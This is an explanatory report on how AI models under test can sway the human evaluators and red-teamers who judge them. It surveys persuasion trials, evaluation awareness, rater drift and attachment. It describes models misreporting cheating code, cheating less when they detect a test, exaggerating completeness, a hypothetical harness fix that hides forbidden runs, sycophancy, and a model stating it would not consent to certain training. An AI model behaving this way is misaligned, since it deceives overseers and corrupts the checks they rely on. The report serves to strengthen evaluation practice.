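# Protecting AI evaluators and red-teamers from being persuaded by the systems they test

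## How a model under test can influence the person testing it

An AI evaluator is a person who measures what an AI model can do, or how it behaves, and reports a verdict that other people act on. A red-teamer is an evaluator who acts as an adversary, trying to make the model behave badly, for example by talking it into giving weapons advice it should refuse. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) offers a working definition of red-teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and adds that the field has no consensus on its scope or on how to assess it. Both kinds of tester may spend many hours talking with the model under test, and current models converse well enough that these conversations can change the verdict.

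Evaluators work inside AI companies, at outside organisations and, for some adversarial testing, as crowd workers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company ran most of the tests itself and that outside evaluators contributed to the decision to launch. (A system card is the document in which a developer publishes a model's test results at release. Fable and Mythos are the same model, but Fable has stricter safeguards.)

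Evaluation verdicts matter because AI companies have committed, at least on paper, to let them constrain their decisions. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have frameworks that link deployment, safeguards and monitoring to risk thresholds, and that evaluations inform those thresholds. A verdict can lead a company to release a model under a given level of protection or to restrict it. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic decided against making Claude Mythos Preview generally available because of the jump in its capabilities, and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. A verdict can also be inconclusive, which is a reason to test further. On a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates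 with a threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

### Why so much of the work is judgement

In that last decision, the verdict differed from the score. Some evaluation resembles marking an exam, such as running fixed test suites. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists these among its methods, along with monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, where there may be no answer key.

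Even where fixed tests exist, they become less useful as models get stronger. When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the model had roughly reached the benchmark scores below which the company could simply rule out the next danger level for automated AI research. Anthropic still ruled that level out, but it relied mainly on "qualitative impressions" of the model's work on long tasks and on a staff survey. None of the 16 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level remote researcher with current or near-future tooling, though some thought it already could with powerful enough tooling.

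By September Anthropic had stopped running the automated research tasks for this purpose, since recent models had passed the highest human baselines on many of them. The most significant factor in clearing Mythos 5.1 was the staff's experience of using it every day. One remaining internal benchmark asks a model to diagnose real faults that company engineers had solved, and on it Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below an older model, Claude Opus 5. Staff had the opposite impression of the two models, and Anthropic suggested that the score might be an artefact of the test. Anthropic may well be right, but the impression came from people who had worked with Mythos 5.1 throughout the pre-release period.

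Experts can disagree even when they use a rubric. Anthropic's red-teamers for chemical and biological weapons rated Mythos 5.1's help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches) to 4 (rare insights on the level of a world-leading expert). Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

Exposure is the amount and kind of direct contact an evaluator has had with the model under test. An unexposed rater judges the recorded evidence without having talked to the model. The people with the most exposure usually know the model best, but the model has also had the most chance to influence them.

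### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and calibration

Persuasion means changing what a person believes or does through communication. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work by El-Sayed and colleagues in dividing it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion appeals to reason and sound argument, while manipulation misrepresents facts or appeals to biases and mental shortcuts. Deception is manipulation in which the model tries to instil a false belief.

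Evaluators should be open to rational persuasion. If a model correctly points out a bug in the grading program, for example, the evaluator should change the verdict. But a sound explanation and a merely plausible one can feel the same to the evaluator, and one conversation can contain both.

Calibration is the match between how confident a person is and how often they are right. Suppose an evaluator issues 20 verdicts of the form "this model will not do X" and is 90 per cent sure of each. If the evaluator is well calibrated, about 18 will be right. If only 14 (70 per cent) are right, the evaluator was overconfident by 20 percentage points, and a manager who planned for two mistakes has six. Bad luck could explain this, but if each verdict independently had a 90 per cent chance of being right, 14 or fewer would be right in only about one in 90 such sets of 20.

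A colleague who got the same 14 right, but had been 70 per cent sure of each, would be well calibrated without being any more accurate. So persuasion can do damage just by making an evaluator surer, even if it changes no verdicts. Measuring calibration also requires verdicts that someone eventually learns were right or wrong, and a verdict such as "this model has no hidden aims" may never be tested conclusively.

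A related fault is drift, in which a person's ratings of the same material change over time. Having the evaluator rerate a fixed transcript or task, called an anchor item, at intervals can reveal drift.

### Four routes of influence

A model can influence its tester most directly through arguments about the evidence. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes running a set of honeypots, tasks with a built-in temptation to cheat, on Claude Fable 5.2. The model seemed almost unbelievably honest. An automatic grader had marked a few runs as cheating, but peralice skimmed them and concluded from the model's descriptions of its solutions that these were false alarms. A closer look showed that they were not, because the model's account gave slightly different numbers from its code, and the difference materially changed what the solution did. This is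 one case from a couple of days' work that peralice calls tentative, but it is a very clear one because the tester had the code available and read the explanation first.

Anthropic's biology and chemistry red-teamers encountered a milder form of this influence. Mythos 5.1 gave them optimistic plans and reassured them that real practical obstacles were not an issue, but readily revised the plans when someone objected. Users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while others tended to carry them forward. This kind of influence has no fixed direction. The reassurance here would lead an evaluator to overrate the model's ability, while the explanation in peralice's case led to an overestimate of the model's honesty.

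Rapport and sympathy can sway a tester even when the model makes no argument. A red-teamer might spend three weeks testing a model that is patient, apologises for its mistakes and helps with the red-teamer's own notes. If the model then partly answers a request it should have refused, the red-teamer may write "misunderstood the question" where they would have recorded a failure in the first week. People form such attachments quickly. Users of ELIZA, a 1960s chat program that mostly turned their own sentences back into questions, believed it understood them. Modern assessments can invite sympathy more openly. Anthropic interviews its models about their circumstances, and the statement Mythos 5.1 makes most consistently in those interviews is that it would not consent to training that shapes its reports about itself. Whether such statements deserve sympathy is a serious question, but the answer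 doesn't affect whether the model passed a safety test.

Influence through the selection of what the evaluator sees is harder to notice. An agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself) may leave a log of several hundred pages and a one-page summary. A tester with forty logs to review will often read only the summary. Anthropic's staff found that Mythos 5.1 often states easily checked guesses as facts and exaggerates how complete its work is, so a tester who does so may think the run went better than it did. The volume of material makes some selection unavoidable. For the same model's alignment assessment, which looks for lying, cheating and similar behaviour, Anthropic generated tens of thousands of targeted transcripts. Experts read hundreds, alongside extensive model-assisted review. If a filter misses the worst transcripts, the experts can judge everything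 they read correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

Finally, a model can influence a test without arguing with anyone if evaluators depend on it to write the test's code or interpret the results. Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the infrastructure for evaluating that same model, to analyse results and to fix problems under time pressure. The company warned that teams in this position may accept code changes they do not fully understand. Suppose a test harness crashes on some runs, and the model proposes a fix that drops those runs from the count. If the crashes happen mostly when the model tries something forbidden, the fix raises the pass rate.

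A developer can reduce this dependence by using a different model. For the Mythos 5.1 assessment, Anthropic asked the earlier Claude Mythos 5 to compare a near-final draft of the alignment findings with the staff's internal discussions, as an experimental extra check. This avoided having Mythos 5.1 review a report about itself, although the reviewer came from the same developer and model family. Mythos 5.1 would have been a worse choice because it grades transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude wrote them.

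A model can influence an evaluator in any of these ways without intending to. In the study by Wachowiak and colleagues, a model given a hidden goal steered most of the decisions it set out to steer, but a model without one can also mislead an evaluator. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers. If people rate confident, friendly, well-organised answers highly, training will produce more of them, and the model can become persuasive without planning to. A mistaken bug fix also does the same damage to a test whether or not the model that wrote it has aims of its own.

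Anthropic used Opus 4.6 to help debug the model's own evaluation. It judged that this posed no significant risk because its training practices were unlikely to produce dangerous coherent goals and it had found no evidence of such goals in the model. The second reason relies on the assessment that the model had helped debug, which makes a finding of no bad intentions less reassuring.

### Two separate problems

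Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, is a separate problem, though it often arises in the same settings. When peralice added one line to the start of a honeypot prompt, saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI and found that all did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's correct objective and telling it an incorrect one both shifted its results substantially, but in opposite directions.

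Test detection changes what the model puts in the transcript, whereas persuasion changes how a rater reads it. Evaluators can tell the two apart by giving the same transcript to a second rater who has not interacted with the model. If the second rater reaches a different verdict, the first rater's judgement needs examining. If both agree, and the model then behaves differently in real use, the test was unrepresentative. The two problems need different remedies, because a more realistic test does not correct the judgement of a rater who has already been persuaded, and a new rater cannot see behaviour that the model never showed.

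Testing a model can also distress evaluators, which is a separate problem from persuasion. Red-teamers read and provoke violent, abusive or otherwise harmful material, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* reports that this content, together with the habit of adversarial thinking, can reduce their productivity or harm them psychologically. They need support for their own sake, even though they may still judge transcripts accurately. A team that watches only for signs of distress will miss evaluators who have been persuaded but feel well.

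### Why parapsychology is a useful comparison

Parapsychology is the study of supposed effects such as telepathy, clairvoyance and moving objects by thought, which its practitioners call psi. Whether or not psi exists, its investigators faced problems similar to those of AI evaluators. They worked for years with subjects who might deceive them and with ambiguous data, such as a run of guesses somewhat above chance, and many had a stake in the answer. Close attention was a weak defence against deception. *Hacking Smartphone ESP Apps* describes a magician who beats chance on a guessing app that the observer installed before they met and watches throughout, partly by taking more trouble over the secret method than any reasonable onlooker would expect. AI evaluators also work with ambiguous behaviour and have a stake in the results. A developer's staff may hope for a clean result, and a researcher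 who studies dangerous behaviour may hope to find some. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes Séb Krier of Google DeepMind, who accuses most papers on scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own aims) of relying on "cherry-picked results", and the Cambridge researcher José Orallo, who complains that some people in the field "are not using the lessons from the past".

Experimenters in parapsychology and other fields use the term "expectancy effect" for a result that comes from what the experimenter expects rather than from the thing under test. One of their defences is blinding, which means withholding information that could bias a judge, such as which model produced a transcript. Another is preregistration, which means fixing and filing the hypotheses, measures and pass criteria before anyone sees the data.

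## How far current models shift expert judgement

*Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured fairly directly how much one working session with a model can change an expert's decisions. The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, whose job is to work out from data what a policy or treatment caused. They were not testing the model they worked with, but they faced decisions much like the ones evaluators face. Anthropic's own summary of the trial, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), begins with the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert decides what to measure and how to read ambiguous evidence. The trial tested whether experts really do make those decisions.

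### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Each participant spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8. The participant had to estimate how much a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme had helped its members, then recommend expanding or ending the programme.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four decisions involved in the analysis, each with two options that a competent analyst could defend. The analyst could measure success as crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. They could compare farms' results after adjusting for other differences between the farms, or use difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed over time. They could assess the whole membership or only the enrolled farms, and could count every farm equally or weight farms by production.

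For each participant, a coin flip set which option the agent would favour on each decision, and a separate flip set the side it would take in the final recommendation. The agent received its side in a hidden system prompt, the instructions a model gets before the conversation starts. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade-press account, the prompt also told the agent to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Nobody told the participants about the assigned sides, and none guessed.

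On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. If the agent had no influence, they would have agreed with it half the time, because a coin flip decided which option it favoured. Herdağdelen and colleagues also express this result as an effect of 72 percentage points. For example, if 86 per cent of analysts choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it, and 14 per cent choose it when the agent favours the alternative, the agent's lean has shifted the choice by 72 points. Assuming the lean never pushed anyone towards the opposite option, the coin flip determined about 72 in every 100 decisions, or about three of a typical participant's four. In the other 28, the analyst would have chosen the same option regardless.

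Many participants had no view to defend. In about three-quarters of the decisions the agent stated its preference before they had taken a position, and in 39 per cent they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Some of the 86 per cent may therefore have gone along with the agent without being persuaded.

But participants who had already taken a side switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them. Disagreement raised switching by an estimated 53 percentage points, so presumably only about 7 per cent switched when the agent agreed. Fifty people made four decisions each, and if the agent spoke first in three-quarters of those 200 decisions, participants could have committed first in only about 50. The exact size of the effect is uncertain with so few cases, although chance alone would produce one this large less than once in a thousand trials.

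The agent had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. Its lean moved recommendations by 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). A rough calculation from that p-value gives a plausible range of about −1 to +35 points, so the result is compatible with either no effect or a substantial one. The lean also produced a 23-point rise in the share of participants whose recommendation contradicted their own estimate, but this was inconclusive too (p = 0.110).

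These weaker results are not very reassuring, because an analyst who has accepted the agent's measure, method, sample and weights has largely settled the recommendation before the agent argues for one. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on those four decisions correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one.

Evaluators make the same kinds of decision. Someone measuring how often an agent cheats must decide whether to count cheating runs or individual cheats, which earlier model to compare the agent with, which runs to include, and how much more to count a serious cheat than a trivial one. An evaluator who discusses these choices with the model under test could ignore all its claims about its own safety and still get a result that reflects the model's preferences.

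The participants' own accounts gave little sign of the agent's influence. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52 per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. KIberblick adds that participants who had followed the agent every time were as sure of their recommendation as everyone else.

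Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture. An evaluator's written reasons also give an incomplete picture. Even if the reasons are good and the evaluator sincerely holds them, a manager can't tell from the text whether the evaluator or the model thought of them first.

The agent did this without deception, by making the best honest case for its side and rarely explaining why a competent analyst might choose the other. KIberblick compares the result to anchoring, the tendency of a first number or proposal to pull later judgements towards it. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring in 1974.

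The trial has several limits. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 of the 50 participants had started, so preregistration gives less protection against choosing an analysis to suit the data. That would be a concern if the result were borderline, but it could hardly explain a 72-point difference between randomly assigned groups. The sample was small, and everyone did the same task with synthetic data. Just under a third of the participants had at most two years' professional experience in analysis, and the participants were new to the subject matter.

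The decisions in the trial also had no right answers, so an analyst whom the agent steered toward one of two defensible options hadn't made a mistake. The trial shows that the agent changed what experts did, but not that it led them into error. The agent never tried to talk experts into an option they couldn't defend, so the trial also leaves open whether a model could do that.

### Models against skilled human persuaders

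Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested deliberate persuasion by models on a much larger scale in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with a model about a neutral topic.

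Some of the human persuaders were ordinary crowd workers. Others had come through a four-round persuasion tournament, worked as professional canvassers, or reached at least the semi-finals of a major international debating competition. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The table gives the average shift that Hackenburg and colleagues found for each group.

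| Persuader | Shift towards the proposal, compared with a neutral chat (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Crowd workers selected by tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

In the first two experiments, no human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the models' average once the researchers allowed for chance. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

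The models lost their lead only when the researchers slowed them down and shortened their messages. Normally the models' replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. With the models held to roughly the debaters' length and pace, their advantage over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0. The restricted models still shifted people by nearly 10 points, and the limits removed only around 30 per cent of their effect.

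The likely reason is the amount of information in each conversation. Unrestricted models made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and restricted ones made about 12. Across the groups of humans and models, the total number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely, while the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false, and their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims.

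The restrictions also took almost 12 points each off people's ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by only 6 or 7. In a short conversation between strangers, the models' edge seems to come more from how much they say than from rapport.

An evaluator can often check a model's claims against logs and code, which is an advantage over someone in an online survey. But there may be many claims to check, and an evaluator who checks only some of them is trusting the model on the rest. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that the agent wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, about eight times the length of a reply in the persuasion experiments. This doesn't imply that the persuasive effect is eight times as large, because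 some of the text is presumably code, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that claims mattered more than length.

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to a model or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence.

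Most of the effect on opinions had worn off when the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. The effect on donations was also no longer detectable.

This offers evaluators limited reassurance, because they usually reach a verdict on a new model within days or weeks. The researchers took no measurements between the end of the conversation and the follow-up months later, so their results don't show how much of the effect remains after a week. The results also don't show whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, which matters more to evaluators than to people who talk to a model once.

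### Hidden objectives and default leanings

The agent in the Anthropic trial concealed its assigned side but argued honestly. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) examines a more hostile case. Participants faced financial or emotional decisions with the help of an AI assistant, which in one condition was a "manipulative agent" with a hidden objective. The paper concludes that people are susceptible to such manipulation.

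This fits what Wachowiak and colleagues found with hidden goals. But people who ask an assistant for advice have little reason to suspect that it is working against them, while evaluators do have a reason and red-teamers are supposed to assume that it is. Their suspicion may help them with a model that lies, but it would have helped the analysts in the Anthropic trial less, because the agent's arguments were sound but incomplete.

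In all these experiments, researchers instructed the models to persuade. A model under test may have no such instructions, and whether it would try to persuade anyone is a separate question. But models do have preferences that they can pass on. In a check reported by KIberblick, the agent from the Anthropic trial chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs when it had no assigned side. An agent choosing at random between two options in each of five decisions would make any particular set of choices about 3 per cent of the time (1 in 32).

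A lean this consistent is a problem for teams. If five evaluators work separately but each asks the same model for advice, and all five reach the same conclusion, their manager may count this as five independent judgements when it is closer to one.

Models can also change people's views without instructions to do so. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research showing that ordinary conversations about politics with general-purpose chatbots can shift political views, and Mythos 5.1's misplaced reassurances to Anthropic's red-teamers are a similar case. Neither finding shows a model trying to persuade anyone, but they suggest that an evaluator's opinion can change when nobody, including the model, intended it.

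### Whether expertise protects

Older research on other professions gives experienced evaluators little reason to expect that they are harder to sway than survey participants. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents had an average of seven to nine years' experience, but the prices influenced them as heavily as they influenced undergraduates. The students admitted that the prices had influenced them, while the estate agents mostly denied it and said they had relied on the property's features, the neighbourhood and their professional judgement. Similarly, the analysts in the Anthropic trial gave the AI agent's arguments as their own reasons and didn't mention the AI agent.

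The Transmitter also describes a study of 50 professional mammogram readers, who read cases with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used the tool. One plausible explanation is that experts relax when the software has marked nothing on an image. Six people is a very small group, and if the researchers chose them by their unaided scores, some of the decline could be because those scores were partly luck. But AI evaluators should take the possibility seriously, since many of them use automatic graders to decide which transcripts to examine closely.

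Knowledge of the topic made a small difference in the persuasion experiments. The models' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Both groups were members of the public.

Experts get more out of AI agents. In Anthropic's analysis of coding sessions, users rated as novices reached a verified success 15 per cent of the time, while those rated intermediate or higher did so 28 to 33 per cent of the time. In sessions that ran into trouble, the rate was 4 per cent for novices and 15 per cent for experts. These results show that experts are better at completing tasks, but not that they are better at resisting influence. The expertise rating also depended partly on whether users corrected Claude or Claude corrected them, so users who corrected Claude were more likely to be rated as experts.

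In the same data, each prompt in an expert's session produced about 3,200 words of output, compared with 600 in a novice's. If people are persuaded by the number of claims they read, experts may be more exposed to persuasion than novices.

Expertise probably helps most when there is an error to find, as it did for some of Anthropic's red-teamers with Mythos 5.1. A good statistician would notice if an agent used the wrong formula. Expertise probably helps much less when both options are defensible and there is no error to notice. An expert may even find it easier to justify whichever option the model suggested. Evaluators are also like the analysts in the Anthropic trial, who knew their methods well but not the subject, because each new model is unfamiliar however many they have tested.

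### The case for doubting the laboratory

Some researchers think these experiments make AI look more persuasive than it is. Linch (2026) accepts that models beat expert humans in controlled tests, in an October article for the research organisation Forethought titled *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*. But Linch estimates that AI is overall somewhere between as persuasive as a median person and as persuasive as a median professional doing their own job, such as a salesperson selling.

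Linch's main reason is that models seem to have had less influence on the world than professional-level persuaders should have. Linch is moderately uncertain, but trusts this impression more than the limited experimental evidence. The experiments are also contrived. A model gets one conversation with a stranger on a prepared topic, and the donations in the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues were fractions of a pound. Linch also cites a 2025 meta-analysis of seven earlier studies that found no significant difference in persuasiveness between models and humans, although the models tested are now old.

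Some of Linch's evidence points the other way. In a test by OpenAI, contractors rated GPT-4o's arguments above about 78 per cent of comparable human ones from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their views. When researchers in Zurich covertly used the same model to post on the forum, its accounts appear to have changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of users. The accounts used invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor. Linch considers the study unethical but more realistic for that reason, since a model with harmful aims would not follow a research ethics code either.

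The disagreement is partly about what counts as persuasion. Linch uses a broad definition that includes capturing attention, building relationships, spreading ideologies and influencing whole populations. A model can be very good at persuading people who are already listening and still have little effect on the world, because most people aren't listening. Hackenburg and colleagues concede a similar limit to their own results, since their models were most persuasive in sustained text conversations, which are hard to bring about unless people are paid to take part.

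Evaluators are paid to read what the model writes and reply to it for hours, so the biggest obstacle to AI persuasion in the outside world, getting people to engage, is missing from their work. Linch's argument is a good reason to doubt that chatbots are about to swing elections, but it gives evaluation teams much less reassurance. Even the professional end of Linch's range is a concern, because few teams would let a competent salesperson from the company whose product they were testing sit beside the tester all day.

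A stronger reason to doubt that these results apply to evaluators is that the participants had little at stake. The analysts in the Anthropic trial worked for a fictional cooperative, and the people in the persuasion experiments lost nothing by changing their minds about a policy. An evaluator may have to defend the verdict to colleagues, a regulator or the public after something goes wrong. People who expect to answer for a decision may look harder at the alternatives, but neither set of experiments tested this.

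### Applying the results to evaluators

None of these trials used AI safety evaluators who were testing the model they talked to, so any figure for evaluators is extrapolated from other people doing other work. Herdağdelen and colleagues list safety research among the fields where deference to AI could settle important decisions, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could use persuasion on the people who audit it, but neither team measured the risk it describes.

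A team can still work out how large the effect would have to be to change a result. Suppose evaluators review 200 runs, and the model passes if no more than 10 count as failures. Six runs are clear failures and another 20 are borderline. An evaluator who had heard nothing from the model would call half of the borderline runs failures, so the model would fail with a total of 16.

The model might instead explain each borderline run in its own favour before the evaluator decides. If the evaluator sides with it as often as the analysts sided with their agent, 86 per cent of the time, only about 3 of the 20 borderline runs count as failures. The total drops to 9 and the model passes, though a colleague could not call any of the evaluator's decisions plainly wrong.

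Evaluators may be more suspicious than the analysts were. If the effect on them were half as large, 36 points instead of 72, they would record 6 or 7 borderline failures, for a total of 12 or 13, and the model would still fail. In this example, the verdict changes only when the effect reaches 60 points. With four clear failures instead of six, an effect of 40 points would change the verdict. With 11 or more clear failures, the model would fail however persuasive its explanations of the borderline runs were.

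## How judgement changes with long exposure

Most of the experiments described so far measured people after one session, but an evaluator may work with the same model for weeks before its release. Multiplying the effect of one session by the number of sessions won't predict the effect of those weeks, because some effects fade as the novelty wears off and others appear only after repeated contact.

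Weeks of contact with a model can change an evaluator's judgement in at least three ways. Their standards can drift, so that they score the same transcript differently in week four than in week one. They can grow attached to the model. They can also collect a lot of favourable evidence that would have looked the same if the model were untrustworthy, which can mislead even an evaluator with steady standards and no feelings about the model.

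### Drifting standards

Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, tested whether researchers rate the same idea consistently. They asked researchers from six departments at Duke University to rate seven short research ideas, and then a second set of seven about three weeks later. Six ideas in each set came from an AI system. The seventh came from a published paper close to the participant's field and was the same in both sets. All the ideas had the same format, and nobody told the participants that one would be repeated.

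An early version of the paper, which excluded three participants whose answers were extremely inconsistent, reported a clear upward drift in ratings of the repeated idea. The latest version has a slightly larger sample and excludes nobody, and the drift is no longer statistically significant.

| | Early version | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 57 | 63 |
| Median gap between ratings | 24 days | 23 days |
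| Average rise on a 0–10 scale | 0.61 points | 0.44 points |
| p-value of the rise | 0.005 | 0.121 |
| Test–retest reliability (ICC) | 0.721 | 0.586 |

Zhang and colleagues also tried eight ways of handling outliers. The average rise was always between 0.31 and 0.48 points, but the p-value ranged from 0.036 to 0.226. This is weak evidence that researchers in general became more lenient.

The evidence that individual researchers were inconsistent is much stronger. The reliability figure in the table is an intraclass correlation, which would be 1 if the second round of ratings perfectly preserved the differences in the first. It was 0.586, meaning that only about 59 per cent of the variation in ratings was stable over three weeks. A rough calculation from the p-value suggests that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2.2 points, so many participants' ratings probably rose or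 fell by two points or more.

If an evaluator rates the same 100 transcripts twice, random changes in individual ratings mostly cancel out, and the average moves by only about 0.2 points. A drift of 0.44 points doesn't cancel out, however many transcripts the evaluator rates. Drift is therefore the bigger threat when comparing averages, though random inconsistency matters more when a verdict depends on a few transcripts.

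After the first round of the study, Zhang and colleagues tuned their AI system to the participants' ratings and used it to choose new ideas for the second. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher, but the unchanged idea's score rose by 0.44. After the researchers subtracted each participant's own drift, the AI's gain became a loss of 0.16, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.77 to a gain of 0.45. The correction removes the evidence that the system improved, but it doesn't prove that the system failed to improve. An evaluation team could also mistake a rater's drift for improvement if one person scored an old model in June and its successor in September. Anchor items, which the person rates again each time, would at least reveal the drift.

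Asking evaluators about their criteria might not reveal that long exposure has changed their judgement. Zhang and colleagues found no significant change in how much weight participants gave to qualities such as originality and clarity.

The study doesn't show that AI caused these changes, because every participant rated AI-generated ideas in both rounds and there was no comparison group without AI material. Neither the length of the gap between rounds nor the order of the ideas explained the changes. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants may have become familiar with the procedure, compared the new ideas with the old ones or learned something between rounds. To check familiarity, they had another 24 researchers rate an identical set of seven ideas twice. Ratings rose by 0.13 points, but the plausible range ran from −0.24 to 0.51, so familiarity could still account for a rise of 0.44.

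### Growing attachment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has run dozens of studies of AI influence with more than 80,000 participants in total (AISI, *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?*, 2026). In the experiment most relevant to long exposure, AISI and researchers at Oxford asked 2,028 British adults to talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025).

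The researchers made five versions of the open model Llama-3.1-70B by adjusting its internal activity directly. The warmest version joked, claimed feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user. The coldest was formal and distant. Each participant got one version at random. Half discussed personal matters with it and the other half debated British policy. In a parallel study, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey a month later.

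In the first session, participants found the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because participants found the warm models less engaging than before and the cold ones more engaging. But the sadness they reported about their conversations being over rose by about 1.9 points a week across all versions, and somewhat faster with the warmer models.

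At the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 per cent did. The odds were about twice as high as in a separate study where people had only one session, although the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two studies. Kirk and colleagues classify 23 per cent of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people who get a warm model instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern.

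This may not be attachment. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when participants were about to lose both daily access to the model and a paid daily task. Since 93 per cent said they had enjoyed the study, some may have been sad about losing the task. Their sense that the model understood them fell during the month, which would be surprising in a deepening friendship. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accept that these bonds can be meaningful, but say the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction.

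An evaluator can become more lenient without being attached to a model in a clinical sense. In an experiment by Kirk and colleagues, participants who talked to the warmer models placed them 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend. Someone who thinks of a model as a friend may be readier to excuse its failures, but the experiment didn't test this because participants didn't have to judge whether the model was safe.

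One belief did change, on a question that some evaluators have to assess. After four weeks, people who had talked to the warmer models answered about 5 points higher on a 100-point scale when asked whether AI is actually conscious and has feelings, though most still thought it is not. After one session the difference was less than 1 point and not significant, so a single-session experiment would have missed the effect.

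The experiment's twenty conversations of five to ten minutes add up to less than three and a half hours. An evaluator can easily spend that long with a model in a day, though nobody knows whether one long day has the same effect as a month of short conversations. Unlike the participants, evaluators are looking for faults, and many of them talk to the model about code or chemistry. In the experiment, personal topics increased people's reliance on the model much more than policy debates did.

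Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version, halfway between the unadjusted model and the warmest one, and extreme warmth put people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little over halfway to that peak. In separate tests, making the model warmer also made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users and validate their opinions. Its sycophancy score rose from 37 per cent at the coldest setting tested to 89 per cent at the warmest. Warmth can therefore make a model pleasant to work with but its answers less informative.

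### Ten conversations that count as none

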